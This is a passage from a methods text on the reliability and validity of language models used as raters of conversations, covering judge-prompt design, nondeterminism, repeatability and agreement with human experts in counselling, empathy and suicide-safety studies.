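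Tapwal and colleagues then had the judge write notes, with quotes, on the summaries' accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving any verdict. The judge then scored each summary using only those notes, and the scores determined the verdict. With this procedure, the share of verdicts that changed after the true labels appeared fell to between 5% and 22%.

Some of that stability may come from ties, since a judge that always answers "tie" can't be swayed. Without labels, the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie under this procedure, while the direct judges almost never did. But ties can't fully explain the stability, because judges that only had to consider the four criteria before deciding also called most unlabelled pairs a tie, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. The study gives no confidence intervals, and the percentages may not hold for larger models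 or for dialogue.

The order of the fields in a record is a weaker version of the same idea. Moore and colleagues put the rationale before the quotes, so the model could choose quotes to fit what it had already written. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), which tests how well models adapt to the customs of a group chat, had the judge list evidence from the message before its reasoning and its true-or-false label, so the evidence could shape both.

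A stricter procedure for conversations would use two calls. The first would collect quotes without a score, and a program would check them. The second would receive the definition, the scale and the checked quotes, but not the transcript, so its score would have to depend on the quotes. The first call would need to include enough of the surrounding turns for the second to understand each quote. A general impression of the conversation could still influence which quotes the first call picked.

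Researchers can test existing records by deleting a quoted passage from the message and rating the message again. If the score falls, but deleting an equally long passage elsewhere doesn't lower it, the quoted words probably affected the original score. If the score stays the same, the quoted words may still have affected it, because another remark in the message could support the same score on its own.

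Even a rationale written before the score may leave out what determined the score. Tapwal and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning looked complete, but it didn't mention a hint the models had used to reach the answer.

### Constructs that leave nothing to quote

A prompt that requires a quote for every claim may lead the model to overlook what a speaker failed to say, which is sometimes among the most important evidence in a conversation. For example, a counsellor who ignores a client's mention of a bereavement shows little empathy, but no single sentence in the transcript contains the omission. The model may focus instead on a less serious fault that it can quote, such as a mildly cold remark.

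No single quote can show that a response is missing. One solution is to code the cue and the response separately, then use a program to find cues without a response. Moore and colleagues had one code for users who express suicidal thoughts and another for chatbots that discourage self-harm or point to outside help. They found that the chatbot did so after 56.4% of the 69 messages confirmed to express suicidal thoughts. For each of the remaining failures, a reader can look up the user's message. In a rating prompt, the equivalent is to ask for a quote of the cue and the number of the turn where the response should have come.

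Patterns across turns are also hard to support with quotes alone. Someone who asks a chatbot what to cook, what to wear and whether to call their sister may be handing over their decisions bit by bit, although each request is ordinary. Three quotes can illustrate the pattern, but a program has to count the turns to show that it is typical of the conversation. In the chat logs, the researchers had to compare thousands of coded messages to establish that a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user had done so. A record for a whole conversation could therefore list both the turns that show the behaviour and the turns where it could have occurred, so that a reader can see examples and how often they occurred.

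## Consistency across runs, models and wordings

A valid record with exact quotes still contains only one score from one call. If Maya's conversation gets a 1, a second call might return a 2. So might another model, or the same model given reworded instructions. Repeated calls, different models and different wordings each test a separate kind of reliability, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the others.

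| What changes | What stays the same | What a different score for Maya would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Model, prompt and settings | Chance affected the score |
| The model | Prompt | The models interpret the definition or the conversation differently |
| The wording | Model, and the meaning of the instructions | The score depends on phrasing that shouldn't matter |

The last row covers only rewordings that keep the meaning. The second version of Maya's definition changed her score from 1 to 2 because it described a different construct, so the change wasn't a failure of reliability.

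*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% agreement between repeated runs of the same judge, but only 76% between different judges. It concludes that the choice of judge may distort a benchmark more than run-to-run noise does.

### Why temperature 0 isn't enough

The temperature setting, $T$, changes the model's probabilities for the next token by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. A program then draws a token at random from the new probabilities, except at temperature 0, where it always picks the likeliest. With the invented probabilities for Maya's score from the discussion of weighted scores, the effect is:

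| Temperature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.602 | 0.386 | 0.006 | 51% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% in theory |

Maya's case is borderline. If the model assigned one score a probability of 0.98, two runs would agree about 96% of the time even at temperature 1.

In practice, temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A provider's server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore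 get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. The lab also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results, which is evidence against the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that such tiny differences change which token the model chooses only when the top two are nearly tied. But a near-tie can occur anywhere in the rationale, and once one word differs, the model is continuing a different text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the numerical variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the probabilities of borderline scores tend to fall.

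*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature 0, GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. But different outputs can still contain the same score. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 judges five times with each of three prompts at temperature 0, and the lowest agreement between runs was 95.54%. Norman and colleagues summarise earlier tests that also found more than 95% identical verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

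Repeatability also depends on the task. On MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette* found that Krippendorff's alpha across three runs was only 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 gave the same judgement all three times in 61.3% of cases. In the psychological-safety study, one model's agreement with the human codes (kappa) varied by about 0.1 over ten runs.

Software that always adds numbers in the same order can make the output identical on every run. That makes a study easier to reproduce, but Maya's score would still be borderline.

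### Four evaluators of Japanese counselling

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared the repeatability of scores with their closeness to expert judgement. It used 18 Japanese-language sessions in which one AI model played a counsellor and another played a client with a problem at work. Some counsellors had only a one-line instruction to be supportive, while others had a structured prompt that required two reflections before every question.

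Fifteen counselling experts rated the sessions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, with eight to ten ratings per session. Four AI systems then rated each session three times on the same qualities. Four of the qualities come from motivational interviewing: cultivating "change talk" (what the client says in favour of change), softening "sustain talk" (what the client says in favour of staying the same), partnership and empathy. The fifth is an overall rating of the counsellor. The table gives the ICC for a single run, the average of the five ICCs, and the average distance from the experts' mean in scale points.

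| System | Change talk | Sustain talk | Partnership | Empathy | Overall | Average ICC | Distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.21 |

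Fable 5's scores were the most repeatable on average, by a margin too small to mean much, but Opus 4.8's were closest to the experts'. GPT-5.5 was almost as repeatable as Fable 5, yet its scores were more than a point away from the experts' on a five-point scale. With only 18 sessions, the individual ICCs are imprecise (the 95% interval for Opus on sustain talk runs from 0.05 to 0.63). Fable 5 ran through the coding tool Claude Code and the others through their providers' programming interfaces, so the comparison is of set-ups as well as models.

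A model can have a high ICC even if it gives most sessions the same score. GPT-5.5 gave an empathy score of exactly 4 in all 36 of its ratings of the 12 sessions with structured prompts, so its ICC of 0.92 came entirely from differences involving the other six sessions. The published spread implies that Opus's runs on sustain talk typically varied by only about a quarter of a point, but its ICC was 0.33 because it gave nearly every session about a 4. The simulated clients put up little resistance, so there was hardly any sustain talk to soften.

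Two of the systems with repeatable scores also reversed the experts' ranking of two versions of a GPT-4 Turbo counsellor. The experts gave the version with the structured prompt an average overall score of 3.22, against 2.39 for the version with the one-line instruction. GPT-5.5 gave them 4.14 and 4.61, and Fable 5 gave them 3.97 and 4.44. Because these scores were repeatable, more runs would not have corrected the order. The models' rubric for the overall score may be partly responsible, because it covers acceptance, openness and belief in the client's strengths, and the counsellor with the one-line instruction was very encouraging. The experts' average is also a rough standard, because individual experts agreed poorly with one another (ICCs of 0.20 to 0.26, and 0.03 for sustain talk).

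### Persistence in students' dialogues

Ober, Zhang and colleagues, in *Using LLMs to Identify Indicators of Persistence from Students’ Dialogues*, tested repeatability over a longer interval. Their data came from 107 middle-school students who were learning English and had worked through maths problems with a teacher and two classmates, all three computer-controlled. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini coded the 10,919 turns for persistence, self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to succeed), interest, perceived challenge and prior knowledge. The team ran each model twice at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), with about two months between runs.

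Kappa between the two occasions was 0.88 to 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the mini model, whatever the temperature. Presumably most turns were easy to code, since the students wrote only about seven words at a time, and temperature matters little when one answer is much more likely than the others. At temperature 1, GPT-4o also invented codes such as "Curiosity", which the researchers removed before the analysis, so the kappas don't reflect that instability. Ober and colleagues suggest matching the temperature to the construct, but the differences are small and each combination had only two runs.

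The choice of model mattered more. At temperature 0, GPT-4o found persistence in 1,191 turns and the mini model in 355. A study that counted persistent students would get very different totals from the two models, although each model would roughly reproduce its own total two months later.

Models can rate a construct consistently and still disagree with human coders, because they can consistently apply a different rule. The models marked between 1,485 and 2,913 turns as showing prior knowledge, with a kappa of about 0.8 between occasions, while the two human coders found no cases. The coders counted only knowledge from outside the task, whereas the models tended to count answers to the questions. For persistence, the models counted requests for help, one coder counted tentative remarks beginning "I think", and the other wanted explicit effort such as "let me try again".

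### Less agreement in longer conversations

Agreement between models can also depend on how much of a conversation they read. In the second experiment of *Stable Personas*, seven models each played people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or people with no description, in 1,370 conversations about their working day. At three points in each conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the conversation so far on a scale from 0 to 36.

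| Turn | ICC(A,1) among the three raters | 95% interval | Average score, high-ADHD personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.51 to 0.92 | 17.5 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.38 to 0.87 | 15.3 |
| 18 | 0.69 | 0.32 to 0.84 | 14.0 |

The ICC fell partly because the personas' scores moved closer together as the conversations went on, which lowers an ICC even if the raters' errors stay the same size. A rough calculation from the published means and spreads suggests that this alone would have lowered it to about 0.78. The ICC fell further than that, so the raters probably disagreed more as well. The paper suggests that they may use different shortcuts for longer text, such as averaging over more material. If one rater averages while another relies on the most striking moment, their scores will differ more as a conversation gets longer.

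The intervals are wide and overlap, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The models also agreed closely with five psychologists, but that comparison used 20 separate written narratives rather than these conversations. A pilot with short excerpts may similarly overstate how well models will agree on full counselling sessions.

### The same instructions in other words

Evidence on reworded prompts is harder to interpret, because most studies change the content along with the phrasing. Anglin and colleagues' 50 prompts contained different rules, and the change of scale that moved 18% of texts into a different third also changed the available answers. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, repeatability hardly differed between the three types of prompt. But repeatability compares each prompt only with itself, so three prompts can each be 96% repeatable and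 still disagree with one another.

A researcher can test wording separately by writing several paraphrases of the prompt that keep every rule, level and example, and rating the same transcripts with each. The researcher then calculates the ICC with the wordings as raters. Each wording needs at least two runs, to separate its effect from chance. If two runs of one wording agree on 90 of 100 transcripts but two wordings agree on only 75, the wording accounts for much of the disagreement.

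### Averaging several ratings

Averaging reduces the part of the error that differs from one rating to the next. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the mean of $k$ ratings from the reliability $\rho$ of a single one:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.60, the mean of three ratings has a reliability of (3 × 0.60)/(1 + 2 × 0.60) = 1.8/2.2 = 0.82. A reliability of 0.60 means that 60% of the variance in single ratings comes from differences between conversations and 40% from error. Averaging three ratings keeps the variance between conversations at 0.60 but divides the error variance by three, from 0.40 to 0.133, which gives 0.60/(0.60 + 0.133) = 0.82. Two ratings would give 0.75, six 0.90 and ten 0.94, so each extra rating adds less than the one before. In Kiuchi and colleagues' results, Opus's ICC for sustain talk rises from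 0.33 for one run to 0.60 for the mean of three, which fits the formula.

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so one rater scoring a conversation too high doesn't make the others more likely to do so. Models with a shared bias break this assumption. Suppose that real differences between conversations account for 0.60 of the variance in each model's scores, an error shared by all the models, such as overrating polite counsellors, accounts for 0.20, and each model's own error accounts for the remaining 0.20. Any two models will correlate at 0.80, because the shared error counts as agreement, and the formula will predict a reliability of 0.92 for the average of three models. But averaging reduces only the models' own errors, here to 0.20/3 = 0.067, so real differences make up 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20 + 0.067) = 0.69 of the variance in the average. Adding more models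 cannot raise that share above 0.75.

Averaging evaluators' ratings doesn't remove a bias they all share. All four counselling evaluators rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points, so their average was 1.50 points too high. For partnership, the average of the four was 0.39 points too high, while Opus alone was almost exactly right.

Repeated runs of one model share that model's biases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that nine of 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run and the other three with two, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". A researcher who can make nine calls per transcript will usually learn more from three models with three wordings each than from nine runs of one prompt on one model.

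### What to record

Other researchers can repeat a rating study only if they know exactly what produced the scores:

| Record | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, how the researchers accessed it, and the dates of the runs |
| Prompt | Full text, including any system message, the examples and the position of the transcript |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, output limit and random seed, with actual values where possible |
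| Runs | Number of runs, the rule for combining them, and any failures and retries |
| Answers | Every raw answer, and not only the final average |

Reporting only that a model ran on "default settings" isn't enough, because defaults change. Kiuchi and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic lowered its default for top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, from 0.999 to 0.99. Reasoning effort can also affect ratings. When they raised it to the maximum, the amount by which Opus's overall quality ratings exceeded the experts' grew from 0.83 to 1.17 points. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI lets users set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps them track changes on its side, but warns that identical requests may still give slightly different outputs over time.

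Providers also retire models, so a long study needs a fixed set of transcripts to score again whenever the model changes. The set should cover every level of the scale and include borderline cases like Maya's. Suppose two runs of the old model agree on 92 of 100 transcripts, but the new model agrees with the old one on only 78, and 19 of the 22 changed scores are higher. The new model tends to score deference higher, and without the fixed set the researcher could mistake a rise in scores that month for a change in the users. The researcher can then score the earlier conversations again with the new model, or report the two periods separately.

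## Agreement with human raters

A model can give almost identical scores on repeated runs and still rank conversations in the opposite order from human experts, as two of the counselling evaluators did. Agreement also depends on which people the researchers choose as raters. Experts know the theory behind a construct, but they are few and expensive. Trained students, like the 27 who checked the psychotherapy ratings, can apply a codebook but have little clinical experience. Crowdworkers, recruited online for short paid tasks, tend to use the everyday meaning of a term. The speakers themselves know how the conversation felt, but they may not notice what the other person did to make them feel that way.

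Groups of raters can have good reasons to score the same conversation differently. If a client feels comforted by a reply that a counselling expert considers dismissive, a model's rating can't match both of theirs.

### Twenty-one questions about empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowdworkers and models on 200 text conversations. In each one, one side describes a personal problem and the other offers support. The team took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, which come with their own questions about empathy:

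| Framework | Conversations | Questions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowdworkers discussing an assigned emotion, about 5 turns | 3 | 5 points |
| EPITOME | A Reddit post about mental health and one reply | 3 | 3 points |
| Perceived Empathy | A personal story and one written reply | 9 | 7 points |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about a problem at work, about 13 turns | 6 | 5 points |

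The three experts, who co-authored the study, were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The experts and three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each answered all 21 questions. The models performed similarly, so the main results use Gemini. The table gives the median quadratic weighted kappa over all 21 questions and the kappas for two of them.

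| Comparison | Median | Encouraging elaboration | Dismissing emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini and the experts' median score | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Crowdworkers' mean and the experts' median score | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The paper gives the crowd's median kappa as 0.20 in its discussion but 0.33 in its results section. The median of the 21 published values is 0.33, so that is the figure to use.

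The experts agreed well on how far someone encouraged elaboration, which a reader can rate by looking for questions, and on practical advice (0.77), which is just as easy to find in a text. They agreed much less on whether a reply communicates an understanding of the other person's experience (0.29), because that takes more inference. Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on questions where they agreed more with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions. For the crowd's agreement with the experts, the same correlation was 0.17.

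Dismissing emotions is an exception, because the experts agreed moderately with each other but Gemini hardly agreed with them. Only 50 conversations had this rating, and if few of them were dismissive, a few cases could determine the kappa. But the experts rated the same 50, so rarity alone doesn't explain the gap. Dismissal can also sound friendly. In one chat the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as everyone's. Four crowdworkers each read it differently, as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding or dismissing emotions.

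The comparison with the crowd somewhat favours Gemini, because its prompt included three examples with expert scores for each dataset, while most of the crowd ratings came from earlier studies with their own instructions. The crowd still agreed with the experts better than Gemini did on three questions, most clearly on whether a reply was relevant (0.56 against 0.23).

### How F1 reversed the order

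Kumar and colleagues also computed F1, which combines precision and recall, treating the experts' median score as the correct answer. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, even though they seem to have agreed better on Perceived Empathy, where their weighted kappa averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 on EPITOME.

The number of points on the scale explains most of this. Random guesses match human ratings more often on EPITOME's three-point scale than on a seven-point scale. F1 also counts it as a complete miss when one rating is 5 and the other is 6, and such near misses are more common on a longer scale.

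Converting the scale to yes or no makes F1 depend on the cut-off, so it doesn't solve the problem. When one expert and the crowd rated whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 between them was 16.4 on the full seven-point scale and ranged from 45 to 94.7 with two categories, depending on the cut-off. A cut-off that puts nearly every conversation in the same category produces a high F1 even if the raters can't tell the conversations apart. Researchers who report a single F1 for a two-category scale should therefore explain how they chose the cut-off, and preferably also report F1 at the other cut-offs.

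Several of the 21 questions also overlap. The team measured this with the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one rating that the other ratings in the framework predict. A factor of 10 means they predict 90%. In the experts' ratings, all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues and eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy exceeded 10. A reply that seemed likely to make someone feel "seen" nearly always seemed likely to make them feel "understood" and "cared for" too, so good agreement on all of these questions is closer to one result than to several. The median for Gemini doesn't depend on them, however, as it would be 0.61 without Perceived Empathy.

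### The people who asked for support

In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had shared a problem (the support-seekers) also rated the reply they received. Kumar and colleagues could compare these ratings with those of the crowd and the experts on six questions. On these, the crowd agreed with the support-seekers better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. A model that agrees closely with the experts would probably also agree poorly with the support-seekers.

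Crowdworkers may agree better with support-seekers than experts do because both groups score generously, rather than because crowdworkers are better at recognising which replies helped. Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that support-seekers were generous too, perhaps out of politeness. Weighted kappa is lower when one group scores consistently higher than the other, so two generous groups will agree better than a generous and a strict one even if they rank the replies no more similarly. Comparing the rank correlations would help separate the two explanations.

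The right reference ratings depend on what the scores are for. A course that teaches counsellors to paraphrase and ask open questions needs expert ratings, because a grateful client may not notice that the counsellor did neither. Researchers studying whether people feel understood need the speakers' own ratings, and agreement of 0.11 is weak support for substituting ratings from experts or from a model that imitates them.

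### Rating a reply or rating an assistant

Agreement also depends on whether the researcher needs a score for each conversation or only an average over many. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 replies from 25 language models to everyday prompts. Online raters scored 300 of these replies on five qualities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every reply except those from its own company's models.

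For single replies, the correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. In this study, deference means that the AI defers to the user, for example by following instructions without offering its own view, and guardedness is the tendency to refuse or add warnings. The table gives ICCs for single replies and correlations for the 25 averages.

| Quality | Humans with each other, per reply (ICC) | Humans and judges, per reply (ICC) | Humans and judges, averaged by model (r) |
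|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Refusals and warnings are easy to spot, but deference is harder to identify in a single reply because an assistant that simply carries out a request may be deferential or may have had nothing to object to. The three judges didn't agree much on deference among themselves either, with an ICC of 0.31 compared with 0.82 for guardedness.

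Averaging over replies cancels many of the errors, as averaging over runs does. Suppose, as an invented example, that real differences between the 25 models have a variance of 1, while everything else that affects a single rating has a variance of 9 for the humans and 4 for the judges. If these other influences are independent, the correlation for single replies is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+9)(1+4)}} = 0.14$$

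Averaging 12 replies from each model divides the 9 and the 4 by 12 but leaves the differences between models unchanged, so the correlation of the averages is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+0.75)(1+0.33)}} = 0.65$$

In the study, each model's human average came from about 37 ratings of roughly 12 replies. For deference, averaging raised the correlation only to 0.38, probably because some errors, such as mistaking one model's brisk style for independence, affected all of its replies and so didn't average out.

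The sample also inflates these correlations, because Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover low, middle and high scores from the judges. When the judges' averages included all 2,500 replies, the correlation with the human averages was 0.63 for guardedness and 0.25 for deference.

The averages can support a claim that one assistant is more guarded than another, but not a decision to flag an individual reply, because the lower figures apply there. Likewise, a clinic could use a model to compare counsellors' average empathy over 50 sessions, even if it shouldn't trust that model to judge one session.

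### Agreeing with an average of experts

Averaging the human raters' scores can also raise agreement, which makes models look better than they are in comparisons with experts. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

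The study distinguishes three things that a supportive reply can do. If someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday because she is selfish, a reply can soothe them ("That must have hurt"), reframe the event ("Could she have been overwhelmed at work?") or endorse their account of who is to blame ("She really is selfish"). Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5 rated each reply on nine behaviours, three for each category. For every behaviour, they first marked whether it was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4.

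Two annotators from a professional counselling programme rated 60 of the replies. Groups of about three lay raters, drawn from a pool of 94 American adults, rated the same 60. The table shows quadratic weighted kappas.

| Comparison | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen and the experts' mean | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and the experts' mean | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
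| Lay raters' mean and the experts' mean | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

On endorsement, both models agreed with the experts' mean much more closely than the experts agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperformed the experts. By the same reasoning, the lay raters in the last row would be as good as the experts (0.41 against 0.40). Yet individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another on endorsement (an ICC of 0.08), and their majority vote missed 12 of the 30 instances that both experts marked.

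A model can agree perfectly with the mean of two experts' scores even when the experts never give a reply the same score. Suppose a strict expert scores three replies 0, 1 and 2, and a lenient one scores them 2, 3 and 4. A model that gives the mean scores of 1, 2 and 3 agrees perfectly with the mean, although nobody has established whether the strict expert, the lenient expert or the model is right.

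The same thing happens when experts differ at random. Suppose that any two experts' scores correlate at $\rho$ and have the same spread. A further expert of the same quality will correlate with the mean of $k$ experts at

$$r_k = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

The new expert's ratings have the same covariance with the mean rating as with any single expert's ratings, but the mean varies less because some of the individual errors cancel out. Dividing the same covariance by a smaller spread gives a higher correlation.

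Kappa behaves roughly like a correlation when raters have similar averages and spreads, so the formula can give a rough check. With $\rho$ = 0.40 and two experts, a third expert should reach about 0.48 on endorsement. The models scored higher, at 0.63 and 0.65, but the 95% interval for the experts' kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If its true value were 0.55, a third expert should reach about 0.62. Sixty replies are too few to tell whether the models did better than a third expert would.

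The formula also changes the interpretation of the empathy results. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median score of three experts, and a fourth expert of the same quality would be expected to reach a kappa of about 0.68 on that comparison. Gemini's median kappa was 0.60, which is below that value, though slightly above the 0.58 between two experts. Gemini's kappa was higher than that of a typical pair of experts on ten of the 21 questions, but clearly higher than the expected value for a fourth expert on only five, including the one on encouraging elaboration.

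A fairer test is to leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert's ratings and the model's with the mean of the other experts' ratings. This requires at least three experts, because with only two, leaving one out leaves no ratings to average across experts.

Chi and colleagues' lay ratings also show that a study can miss differences between replies if it uses people's general impressions as its reference. Replies in the role of a friend contained more endorsement and less reframing than those in the role of a therapist, but the lay raters found the two kinds about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Training a model to predict these helpfulness ratings would therefore do little to help it detect endorsement.

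### Clinicians and a safety rubric

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, report both kinds of comparison. They tested VERA-MH, an automated safety evaluation. One model plays a person who may be at risk of suicide, a chatbot responds, and another model judges the conversation. The judge rates whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. The possible ratings are "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

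Six clinicians at Spring Health, the company that developed the VERA-MH evaluation, rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. The clinicians' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. GPT-4o's alpha with their majority rating was 0.81, and the alphas for the four judge models that the team tried ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), which describes the whole evaluation, gives the agreement between models and experts only as "at least 0.77".

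Like a mean, the majority rating has the advantage of removing some of the individual clinicians' deviations. When the team added GPT-4o to the individual clinicians as another rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it. The clinicians disagreed with one another in 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, and GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350. So on this rubric GPT-4o agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, and the 0.81 isn't evidence that it did better.

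The rubric's structure may also raise these figures. If a rater finds no sign of risk, the other four dimensions automatically become "not relevant", so agreement on one decision can count as agreement on five. In checks that allowed for this or for the severity of the disagreements, alpha between models and clinicians ranged from 0.71 to 0.79.

Judges can make worrying errors even when the overall alpha is good. The four judges recognised only 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians' majority rated as having high potential for harm. The clinicians sometimes disagreed completely with each other. Their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which suggests that parts of the rubric were still open to interpretation.

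### Seven points against three

*Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared scores that models and trained psychology students gave on different scales. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 951 Chinese and English counselling sessions from books and blogs on 11 aspects of the working alliance, such as clear goals and active listening. Its safety filter blocked 65 of the sessions, which DeepSeek-R1 rated instead. The models used every score from 1 to 7. The students used the same rubric but only the scores 1, 4 and 7, because they found finer distinctions too hard to make from transcripts.

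To compare the two sets, the researchers converted the models' scores to 1, 4 or 7. This can exaggerate a small difference or hide a larger one. If the boundary lies between 5 and 6, for example, a 5 becomes a 4 and a 6 becomes a 7, so a one-point difference becomes a three-point difference. A 3 and a 5 might both become a 4.

| Comparison | Sessions | Correlation | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
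| Models and students | 951 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Students and other students | 100 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The study concludes that the models were about as consistent with the students as the students were with each other. This fairly describes the correlations, but the average differences are harder to compare, because any disagreement between two students on one item is at least three points and only the models' scores had to be converted. Having the models rate a sample directly on the three-point scale would show how much of the difference comes from the conversion.

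Matching the students is also a weak test, because their scores contain a good deal of error. The ICC between students was 0.52 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.67). The correlation of 0.59 is somewhat higher than the 0.50 that older models reached in the 2024 working-alliance study, but the two studies used different sessions, rubrics and raters.

The researchers also trained a smaller program to predict the language models' scores. On 300 sessions from another dataset, its predictions correlated at 0.35 with Gemini's ratings. This result does not show how well the program would agree with a counsellor.

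### Lenient judges

A model may agree with people about as often as they agree with one another and still make most of its errors in the same direction. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early version of the suicide-safety judge that rated 88% of chatbot behaviour as best practice, while clinicians gave that rating 46% of the time. The judge never used the worst category, "actively damaging", which made up 7% of the clinicians' ratings.

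This was hard to see from the judge's rate of agreement. Depending on the dimension, the judge matched individual clinicians in 41% to 60% of cases, while clinicians matched one another in 36% to 48%. A program that always answered "best practice" would have matched the clinicians in 46% of cases.

The later version of VERA-MH no longer had this overall bias. GPT-4o was more severe than the clinicians' majority in 6.6% of comparisons and more lenient in another 6.6%. The developers had replaced a single prompt containing the whole rubric with a series of narrow, mostly yes-or-no questions about particular harmful behaviours or omissions. Belli and colleagues found that this made both clinicians and models more consistent. But the rubric's wording, the clinicians' training and the models had also changed, so the new format may not explain all of the improvement.

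The balanced total also hides differences between dimensions. When GPT-4o rated whether the chatbot guided users to human help, it was too severe in 13.3% of comparisons and too lenient in 5.3%. For respecting the limits of an AI, it was too lenient in 15.8% and too severe in 11.8%. A developer using the scores to decide what to fix could work on the wrong problem.

LLM raters can be more lenient or stricter than human raters. All four LLM evaluators of Japanese counselling rated overall quality higher than the experts did, but in the working-alliance study the models gave lower scores than the students, averaging 4.91 against the students' 5.37. The human raters used for comparison may themselves be generous or strict, as the crowdworkers' high empathy ratings show. Researchers therefore need to report, for each construct, the signed average difference between the model's ratings and those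 of a specified group of people.

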